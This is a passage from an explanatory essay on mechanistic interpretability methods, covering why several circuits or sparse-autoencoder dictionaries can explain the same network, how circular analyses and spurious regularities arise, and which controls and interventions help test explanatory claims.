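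However, Méloux and colleagues' version of IIA swaps only one variable at a time. If we start with no true inputs and take both *p* and *r* from the run with one true input, the sum is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so the output is false, although the formula predicts true. The placement with *q* and *r* fails in the same way. In the trained network, too, if both placements pass every single swap, each must fail some double swap, because the double swap for one placement produces the same state as a single swap for the other, and the two placements predict different outputs for that state.

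The stricter test still allows more than one answer. Three placements in the hand-built network pass every single and double swap, and each correctly divides up the same sum. One puts "at least one" in *p* and *q* together and "not both" in *r*. The other two put "at least one" in a single unit, one in *p* alone and the other in *q* alone, and "not both" in the remaining two units.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the trained networks. When Méloux and colleagues widened the two hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the numbers, up to about four functions. This gives some reason to hope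 that networks trained on more tasks have fewer alternative explanations, but the numbers never came close to one.

They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They searched its last few layers, which have three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid circuits. These small layers resemble the toy networks, so the result is weak evidence about large language models.

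### Circuits in larger language models

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In their copying task, a text contains five random words and a target word, then ten other words, then the first five again, and the model has to continue with the target. The researchers prepared four versions of the task with words from different frequency ranges, from rare to very common, and a fifth with a natural mixture.

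The circuits come from ACDC, a method that removes a link between components whenever doing so barely changes the model's output. Three runs for each version and model produced 75 circuits. Exhaustive search is impossible here, so these are a sample from an unknown number of circuits that would work.

In the largest model, two circuits for the same frequency range shared on average 38.5% of the links that appeared in either, while two circuits for different ranges shared 36.6%. The gap is small but statistically reliable in all five models, so someone comparing only the links might conclude that the models process rare and common words differently.

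Bayat Makou and colleagues found no good evidence of such a difference. They added the links that ACDC had selected for only one frequency range to the links common to all five versions. The resulting gain in accuracy on the other ranges was 81% to 97% of the gain on the links' own range. In the four larger models, the links that appeared in at least three of the five versions alone recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. When the researchers swapped internal states between texts with rare and common words, the output of these models followed the swapped state at least 94% of the time.

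To check that the test could detect a difference, they built a task that has one. Small transformers had to copy from the text after one cue and answer from a memorised table after another. Separate experiments confirmed that six of these networks used different components for the two rules. In those six, links specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, and circuits for different rules shared 21% of their links, compared with 79% for circuits from repeated runs on the same rule.

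The circuits are not fully interchangeable. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found with rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, while circuits found with common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words. The difference did not appear in a second task, subject-verb agreement, although the rest of the result held.

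It is also unclear whether the models contain several complete mechanisms or one redundant mechanism that ACDC prunes in different ways. Removing any one of the 75 circuits left an accuracy of at most 0.44%. This fits a single redundant mechanism better, because an independent backup should have kept working. Settling the question would require removing several circuits in different combinations.

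### When the smallest set is unique

Researchers can sometimes get a unique answer by asking a narrower question. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer in sentences such as "After Ann and Ben met, Ben gave the book to". The researchers replaced the heads' outputs at the last word with those from a sentence in which Ann is the repeated name. The swap succeeds if the model then prefers "Ben" to "Ann".

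They chose the 14 most influential heads in GPT-2 small and tested all 16,384 subsets on 2,048 pairs of sentences. They did the same for five models with the same architecture that differ from one another only in random seed. All six models are at least 98.9% accurate on the task.

| Model | Best pair of heads | Best three heads | Heads needed for 90% | Heads needed for 95% | Interventions to confirm the 90% claim |
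|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 | 93,916 |
| Seed 21 | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 528 |
| Seed 49 | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 | 43,756 |
| Seed 81 | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 | 391 |
| Seed 343 | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 | 72,728 |
| Seed 777 | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 656 |

In every model, only one set of the smallest size among the 14 heads reaches 90%. In the five seeded models, this set is a pair, and no other pair among all 10,296 in the network reaches 90%. Non-uniqueness means that one network has several explanations, so the differences between rows don't count as non-uniqueness, because they are between different networks that solve the same task.

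The uniqueness depends on how the researchers posed the question. Larger sets also work, and requiring 95% instead of 90% changes the result for three of the six models. The finding covers only attention heads at the last word. It identifies where the answer passes through, but several algorithms could have produced that answer.

The last column gives the median number of interventions needed to show, with at most a 5% chance of error, that some set of the given size exceeds 90%. He and colleagues derive a lower limit for the average cost of any such claim:

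$$N\ge\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

Here α is the permitted chance of error, and *D*\* is the average information one intervention provides against the alternative that is hardest to rule out, when the researcher chooses interventions optimally. If a set's true success rate is 94%, showing that it exceeds 90% takes at least about 290 interventions. If the true rate is 90.5%, the minimum is about 21,000. Near the threshold, halving the gap between the true rate and the threshold roughly quadruples the minimum number of interventions.

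The formula also applies to rival explanations. If two of them predict the same results for every experiment a researcher can perform, *D*\* is zero and no amount of data will distinguish them. Input–output tests alone cannot tell apart two networks that behave the same, however much their mechanisms differ. A single internal recording or intervention may be enough to do so.

He and colleagues also tested larger models, with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and confirmed 220 of 223 claims that a certain number of heads is enough. Finding one working set proves such a claim, so the proof doesn't show that the set is unique. Ruling out every smaller set takes much more work. Showing that no pair of heads was enough in a model took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions, or somewhat more.

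### Dictionaries from different runs and of different sizes

Features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) vary in similar ways. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 entries, the runs shared only 30% of their features. The overlap depended on the type of SAE. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations but should not be read as a complete list of the features the model uses.

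Leask and colleagues (2025) compared SAE dictionaries of different sizes in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Some entries in a larger dictionary can replace similar ones in a smaller dictionary, while others add information the smaller one lacks. They also trained a second SAE on the directions in a large dictionary. It often split an entry into more general ones, for example "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

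The penalty on active entries partly explains this. A larger dictionary can lower the penalty by giving a common combination of features its own entry, as with the earlier entry for red squares.

These comparisons cover only the features. Two dictionaries with little overlap could still support the same predictions about the network, as the copying circuits did. Bayat Makou and colleagues leave open whether circuits made of SAE or transcoder features vary as much as circuits made of whole components.

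### Translations and rivals

Some accounts differ only in vocabulary. Another of the four formulas that fitted the second XOR network is "it is false that both inputs are true or neither is". It uses the same neurons as "at least one, and not both" but reverses which values count as true, so counting the two separately overstates the disagreement. The two descriptions of the product *ab* are also translations of each other, since each intervention in one vocabulary has an exact counterpart in the other.

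Accounts are rivals if they predict different results for a test nobody has run. In the hand-built network, an account that places "at least one" in *p* may leave *q* out, or it may include the claim that *q* plays no part. The second version predicts that swapping *q* changes nothing, which is false. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers give causal evidence for leaving a component out, because ordinary IIA doesn't test components outside the proposed variables.

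Rival accounts can also agree because the inputs are too limited. The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a model with two inputs that are always equal, only the first of which affects the output. A simpler model that attributes the output to the second input still passes the post's test for causal abstraction, because the test requires only that each intervention on an intermediate variable of the simpler model match some intervention on the detailed one. The simpler model would give the wrong answer if the inputs differed.

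One commenter proposes adding the condition "the inputs are equal" to the explanation. The post's author replies that this would make the predictions correct but not make the explanation good, because the stated cause would still be wrong. The author is right if the aim is to describe the mechanism, but the condition still helps other researchers choose which input to try next. Another commenter raises a version of Goodman's problem, that a model can match the explanation on every tested input and fail to match it on others.

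### Checking where the remaining accounts agree

Researchers who can list the rival accounts may not need to choose between them. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that starts with a set of causal models that all fit the observations. It finds an intervention on which at least two models disagree, performs it on the real system, and discards every model that predicted the wrong result. It repeats this until no permitted intervention below a chosen cost can separate the remaining models. If the original set included the true model, the remaining models all agree with it on every such intervention.

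If each intervention gives a yes-or-no result, telling *C* groups of models apart takes at least log₂ *C* interventions in the worst case, so 1,000 groups need at least ten. More data of the original kind may never separate them, because some situations occur only under intervention.

Khanzadeh and colleagues tried the procedure on image classifiers that read three coloured digits. In the training images, the ink colour depended on the size of the digit, so a network could use either shape or colour. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. When the researchers edited a single digit, however, the networks disagreed with the shape-based labels in 26% of cases, as often as the colour-based labels did. On average, 13.6 edits per image were enough to certify what a network was responding to.

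The guarantee depends on the true model being among the candidates. In the hand-built XOR network, suppose the only two candidates are "*p* holds 'at least one' and *q* plays no part" and the same claim with *p* and *q* exchanged. We start with no true inputs and swap in *p* from a run with one true input. The output becomes true, which eliminates the second candidate, so the procedure stops and certifies the first. But swapping in *q* alone would also have made the output true, which the surviving candidate rules out.

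Khanzadeh and colleagues observed this problem in networks that bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on. In those cases, some certificates were invalid but showed no sign of it. Running twenty additional interventions, chosen at random, is an easy check, but it exposed only 69% of the invalid certificates.

### What to report when several accounts remain

One response is to add assumptions until a single account is left, as the anchor conditions do for factor graphs. This makes sense if there are independent reasons to expect the network to satisfy those assumptions. A preference for simplicity is often too weak to leave only one account. Méloux and colleagues found that it left more than one explanation in their experiments, and they ask why one extra node should be enough to dismiss an entirely different account. When He and colleagues asked for the smallest sets, they got unique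 ones, but these changed with the threshold.

Researchers could instead report all the accounts that remain, or at least what those accounts have in common. For the copying task, they could run ACDC several times and keep the links that most runs select. This is a better summary than any single circuit, although it can miss alternatives that ACDC rarely finds. The shared parts may also be too little to explain the behaviour. In the hand-built network, no unit holds "at least one" in all three placements, so a report of only what the placements share would give no location for that variable.

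A third option is to accept different accounts for different purposes. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can support prediction and control even if it isn't the only one. One set of sufficient components may be enough to steer a network. But to remove a behaviour, researchers also have to know about the other routes to it, or the network may continue to produce it. Accepting several accounts is reasonable once researchers have checked that the accounts agree on the interventions that matter for the purpose.

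A joint search could return every pair of features and regularities that scores close to the best, not just the top-scoring one. The next experiment should then use an intervention or input for which those pairs predict different results. If no experiment that matters would distinguish them, researchers can pick whichever description is easiest to use.

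## Circular evidence and spurious regularities

A joint search selects features partly because they obey simple regularities, so finding that they do may reveal nothing about the network. Evidence for a regularity is circular if the choice of features already guaranteed that evidence or made it likely, though the regularity may still be true. A spurious regularity holds in the data or tests used to find it but fails on new data or interventions. Circular evidence makes spurious regularities look as well supported as true ones.

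### How physicists learned to measure temperature

Features and regularities can depend on each other without causing a problem. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), Hasok Chang describes a similar dependence in physics. A mercury thermometer with evenly spaced marks is accurate only if mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter. Testing this requires comparing mercury's volume with its temperature, which takes a thermometer.

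In the 1840s Victor Regnault tested thermometers in a way that assumed very little about heat: he required only that thermometers of the same kind agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different sorts of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so Regnault preferred air thermometers. Their agreement didn't prove that air expands evenly, because all air thermometers could share an error, but they could have failed the test, as the mercury thermometers did.

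### Tests that could have failed

Clark Glymour's *Theory and Evidence* (1980) gives a general condition for using a theory to test itself. In what he calls bootstrapping, researchers may use one part of a theory to calculate a quantity, then use that quantity to test another part, or even the same part. The test counts only if other possible measurements would have contradicted the hypothesis being tested.

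Suppose we hypothesize that a gas obeys *PV* = *cT*, with an unknown constant *c*. We measure a pressure of 1, a volume of 30 and a temperature of 300, which gives *c* = 0.1. This doesn't test the law, because any three positive numbers would have given some value of *c*. We then heat the gas to 360 without changing its volume. The law predicts a pressure of 1.2, and a reading of 1.3 would contradict it. The second measurement therefore tests the law, even though we used the law to calculate *c*.

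A feature that someone chose to satisfy a regularity is like the constant *c*. Suppose the residual stream has 100 dimensions, and we look for a direction *v* along which the value doubles from one layer to the next. If *h* and *h*′ are the activations at the two layers, we need

$$v\cdot h' = 2\,v\cdot h,\qquad\text{or}\qquad v\cdot(h'-2h)=0$$

Each input gives one linear equation for the 100 entries of *v*. With 99 inputs or fewer, a nonzero solution exists whatever the network does, so finding one is no evidence for the regularity. With 1,000 inputs, an exact solution would be strong evidence, even if the search had used all of them, because most networks would have no such direction. The dependence is therefore harmless when the data impose many more conditions than the search can satisfy by adjusting the features.

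A low loss in contrast-consistent search does not meet Glymour's condition for evidence about truth, because a probe for any clear-cut property of the questions could also achieve a low loss.

### Selecting and testing on the same data

Real regularities are rarely exact, so researchers need to know how good a fit selection alone would produce. Neuroscientists have studied this problem in detail. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) defines a circular analysis as one whose assumptions distort its results. A common cause is "double dipping", using the same data to choose what to analyse and then to analyse it. This is harmless if the result would be statistically independent of the selection when there is no real effect. For example, researchers can safely choose a brain region by its anatomy.

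In one demonstration, people in a brain scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used all the data to select the voxels (small blocks of brain tissue) whose activity differed between conditions. They split the data into one half for training a classifier and another for testing it only after making this selection. The classifier seemed to identify both the type of object and the judgement with more than 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. But it did equally well when they replaced the brain data with random numbers.

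Selecting the voxels without the test data reduced accuracy on the random numbers to chance. On the brain data, accuracy for the judgement also fell to chance, while accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75%. Part of the original finding was therefore real, but the circular analysis could not show which part. An interpretability researcher can make this mistake by using all the texts to choose the best layer or SAE entry and then reporting its accuracy on a "held-out" half.

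Careful statistics at the selection stage don't prevent the bias. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a region that responded equally to conditions A and B but not to condition D. They used a properly corrected test to find voxels that were more active in A than in D, then compared A with B on the same data. They found a false difference in 20 of 100 simulations, when about five would be expected at the threshold used. This happened because random noise that raised a voxel's activity in A also made that voxel more likely to be selected.

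Sorting can mislead in a similar way. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a group of neurons whose average activity doesn't change after a manipulation. If researchers split the neurons by their activity before the manipulation, the less active ones seem to become more active and the others less active. Noise alone can cause this, because a neuron whose first reading was unusually low by chance will usually have a higher one next time. The same would happen to SAE entries sorted by noisy estimates of their average activation.

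Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one analysis of this kind in 57 of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They don't think all 57 papers were wrong, since the distortion may have been small or irrelevant to the main claim.

Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, uses "circular" more broadly, for analyses that present existing knowledge as a new discovery. He estimates that the problem affected more than three thousand studies in a decade, and recommends testing each proposed discovery against a benchmark model of existing knowledge. For language models, a benchmark could predict the relations between features from word order alone. A link from nationality features to features for the nouns that follow nationality words would then be a discovery about the network only if it were stronger than the benchmark predicts.

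### Chance regularities in large searches

A search over many candidate features will find strong correlations even if no two of them are related. Over *n* samples, the measured correlation between two unrelated quantities varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√*n*. The largest of *N* such correlations is roughly

$$r_{\max}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}}$$

An SAE with 16,000 entries has about 128 million pairs of entries. Among that many pairs, the largest correlation expected by chance is about 0.19 with 1,000 samples and 0.06 with 10,000.

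The formula assumes that the samples are independent and that a few extreme values don't dominate the correlations. Tokens from the same text aren't independent, because neighbouring tokens often have similar activations. 10,000 tokens from 1,000 short texts may therefore contain little more information than 1,000 independent samples.

SAE entries violate the second assumption because they are rarely active. Suppose each of the 16,000 entries is active on exactly five of 1,000 tokens, chosen at random, and we record only whether it is active. About 77 pairs will share three of their five tokens by chance, which gives a correlation of 0.60. The formula can therefore be far too optimistic for rare features.

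A joint search has even more freedom because it can adjust the features to make them correlate. The table gives approximate chance correlations for unrelated Gaussian quantities when nothing limits the fit.

| What the search can choose | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| One of 128 million fixed pairs | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| A direction in a 768-neuron layer, to match one fixed quantity | 0.88 | 0.28 |
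| A direction in each of two 768-neuron layers, to match each other | 1.00 | 0.53 |

The correlation in the last row is perfect because the two directions together have 1,536 adjustable entries, more than the number of samples. The search would find a perfect correlation even if the two layers belonged to unrelated networks that had processed different texts.

Testing on new data removes this advantage if the features stay fixed. On 1,000 new samples, unrelated features will have a correlation near zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.03, regardless of which row of the table they came from.

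A fresh sample can also reveal weak regularities that a large search would miss. In the example with 16,000 entries and 1,000 samples, roughly 250 unrelated pairs would exceed 0.15, so a real correlation of 0.15 wouldn't stand out. Suppose a researcher keeps only the pairs above 0.15 and measures them again on a fresh sample. The chance that any of the unrelated pairs exceeds 0.12 this time is less than 5%, while a pair with a real correlation of 0.15 would exceed it about five times in six.

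If researchers revise the features after a failure and return to the same sample, that sample becomes part of the search and is no longer fresh evidence. Collecting a new sample each time helps, but they still have to count the attempts, because twenty independent tests of unrelated features at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one success.

### Regularities that the training method creates

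Fresh text can't expose a regularity that the training method has built into the features. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an example called feature absorption. The researchers looked for SAE entries that represent a word's first letter. Some entries seemed to mean "starts with S" but were inactive on particular S words, such as "short". A separate entry for "short" also contained the first-letter information.

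The sparsity penalty encourages it for the same reason that the penalty can favour a separate entry for red squares. If the entry for "short" points along the sum of the "starts with S" direction and the word's own direction, that entry alone can reconstruct the activations, so "short" needs one active entry instead of two.

Absorption reverses the apparent relation between the two features. Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, but the "starts with S" entry is never active on it. Someone who searched the dictionary for regularities would conclude that the two features exclude each other, and this pattern would hold on millions of new words. An intervention could reveal the error, because turning off the "starts with S" entry would leave the first-letter information in "short" untouched.

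Chanin and colleagues detected absorption by comparing the entries with probes they had trained on labelled first letters. This requires knowing which concept to look for, so there is no similar check for a concept nobody has thought of. More generally, if training penalises features for being active together, finding that they rarely are can't count as a discovery about the network.

### Patching through a dormant pathway

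Intervention tests can also be circular if researchers choose a feature because intervening on it has the desired effect. Distributed alignment search (DAS) chooses features this way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that DAS can find a direction that produces the desired effect under intervention, even though the network doesn't appear to use that direction in normal runs.

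Their simplest example is a network that copies its input *x*. Its three hidden units and its output are

$$h_1=x,\qquad h_2=0,\qquad h_3=x,\qquad y=2h_2+h_3$$

The first unit is disconnected, because it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, because it is always zero but would affect the output if something changed it. In normal runs, the input reaches the output through *h*₃.

Running the network on 1 gives the hidden state (1, 0, 1), and running it on 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Suppose we patch values from the second run into the first. Patching *h*₃ changes the output to 5, as expected, while patching only *h*₁ or only *h*₂ does nothing. If we patch along the direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂, their sum has to rise from 1 to 5, so each rises by 2. The state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5. This happens because the patch uses the difference in *h*₁, which is disconnected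 from the output, to change *h*₂, which affects the output but is normally dormant.

The MLP layers of a transformer leave room for many such combinations. In GPT-2 small, each has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues studied a task in which the model should complete a sentence containing two names with the one that appears only once. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which name comes first, searching both the residual stream and an MLP layer in which earlier research had found no significant contribution to the task.

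The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed on average. A value above 100% means that the patch reversed the average preference.

| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
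| The learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the MLP removed almost half the preference, although patching the whole layer slightly strengthened it. Most of the direction's effect depended on its disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the patch activated a normally dormant pathway. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect without its disconnected part, and they regard it as a success for DAS.

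Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see these cases as facts about distributed representations, not as illusions. They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak because the patch changes only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They often see much higher values in their own work, such as 85% in a study of another language model. Makelov and colleagues prefer the graded measure because several components may share a signal, so a component can matter without changing the answer by itself.

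Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for disconnected parts can reject good features, using *h*₃ in the toy network as an example. Removing the disconnected part of *h*₃ leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector gives an output of only 1.8 instead of 5. But they didn't rescale the vector to length one, as a patch along that direction requires. They expect rescaling to increase the discrepancy, but it brings the output back to 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 after its disconnected part is removed and the result is rescaled, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in the toy network, which supports some of Wu and colleagues' doubts about the test, but not their calculation.

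The disagreement is partly about which claim the patch should support. The patch shows that changing this direction can influence the model's answer, but not that the MLP passes on the order of the names in normal runs. The result for the whole layer suggests that the MLP doesn't.

### Testing with other kinds of intervention

Researchers can find such errors more easily by choosing a feature with one kind of intervention and testing it with another. After learning a direction from swaps, they could remove it, replace the whole layer, or set several variables at once.

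*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows why adding interventions to a test helps. In its example, units *A* and *B* both copy a true-or-false input, and the output is true if either unit is true. If we fix either unit at false, the network still gives the right output for every input, so the explanation that only *A* matters and the explanation that only *B* matters both pass. But if the input is false and we set *A* to true, the output becomes true, which contradicts the explanation that only *B* matters. The paper proves that adding interventions can remove explanations from the set that fits exactly but can't add any.

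In a larger network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will expose an error, because a redundant pathway may work only in some contexts. A failure can also be hard to interpret if the intervention puts the network into a state that never occurs in practice.

### Random networks and shuffled labels

Another safeguard is to run the whole analysis on something that can't contain the proposed mechanism. In 2009 Bennett and colleagues placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found apparent brain activity related to the photographs, because it tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests.

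A neural network with random weights can serve the same purpose as the salmon. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on such networks and measured how well short automated descriptions predicted when the entries were active. The scores were similar to those for trained networks. One likely reason is that even random layers give different words different activations. An entry that is active on a single word is easy to describe, even if the network has learned nothing about that word.

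*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a statistical test. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to *B* random ones. If *k* of the random networks score at least as high as the trained one, then

$$p=\frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01. If three of them match the trained network, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04.

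The paper applied the test to probes on two language models. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT. Probes on the random versions can do well because individual words reveal much of a review's sentiment, and random layers preserve information about words. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, and its advantage grew in later layers. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than random networks.

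A third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. The control networks kept the learned embeddings and had random weights everywhere else. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. Random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly above 45%. The trained network was clearly better than the controls by the final layers, but most of the geographical information was already in the embeddings. Comparing the trained network only with guessing would have made all of this information appear to come from the later layers.

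The choice of control therefore matters. Shuffling the labels shows whether a probe is flexible enough to fit arbitrary answers. The sentiment probes would pass that check because they beat guessing even on random networks, but they fail the comparison with those networks. Randomising every weight shows whether training made a difference, and randomising all but the embeddings shows whether training the later layers did.

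Passing all of these controls wouldn't show that the proposed regularity is the right one, because a trained network differs from a random one in many ways, any of which could raise the score. A better control for a specific algorithm is a network that learned the same task with a different algorithm, as in the earlier test with two logical formulas. Failing a control also doesn't prove that a feature is absent, because the random networks may score highly for a different reason.

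### Planted algorithms and repeated runs

Researchers can build a network around a known algorithm, either by setting its weights or by training it to hold particular intermediate values. If a search misses the planted algorithm, or finds one that isn't there, the method or its settings are at fault. Success is harder to generalise, as parameter decomposition with random masks worked on toy networks but failed on a language model. Planted examples also tend to satisfy the method's assumptions. For example, the artificial factor graphs all had the anchors that the method assumes.

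Repeating a search with different random starting values can expose a result that depends on one lucky run. However, runs can also agree because they share the same error, as Regnault's air thermometers could. A sparsity penalty favors absorbing "starts with S" into "short" in every SAE trained with it, so the same false regularity could appear in all of them.

Disagreement between runs also does not show that a regularity is spurious, since dictionaries that share few features may still support the same predictions. Comparing the runs' predictions for a new intervention is therefore more informative than counting the features they share.

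### Stating the assumptions

Some errors pass every test that researchers run, so readers also need to know what the conclusion assumes. Joshi and colleagues recommend stating which quantity a study measures, which interventions it covers and which explanations the evidence can't distinguish. For example, they describe a type of SAE trained on pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. If sentiment and topic always change together in those pairs, the method can't separate them, however many pairs it receives.

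Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose a similar rule. Anyone who makes a causal claim should list the assumptions it needs, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if those assumptions failed. For activation patching, one such assumption is that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway. For SAEs, one is that the entries match the network's own features rather than an arbitrary alternative.

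One study examined ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. Five treated a score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as support for a causal claim without saying what else the claim required. Another three did so in part. One person coded these papers, and the sample wasn't random. Two people then coded 30 papers and again found no such section. But they saw only the titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could have missed assumptions stated in the main text. They also disagreed about how much 43% of the papers disclosed.

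When researchers state an assumption, it may still be false, but readers know which experiment would test it. For example, if they state that their conclusion depends on the patch not activating a dormant pathway, a reader can patch the whole layer and see whether the effect disappears.
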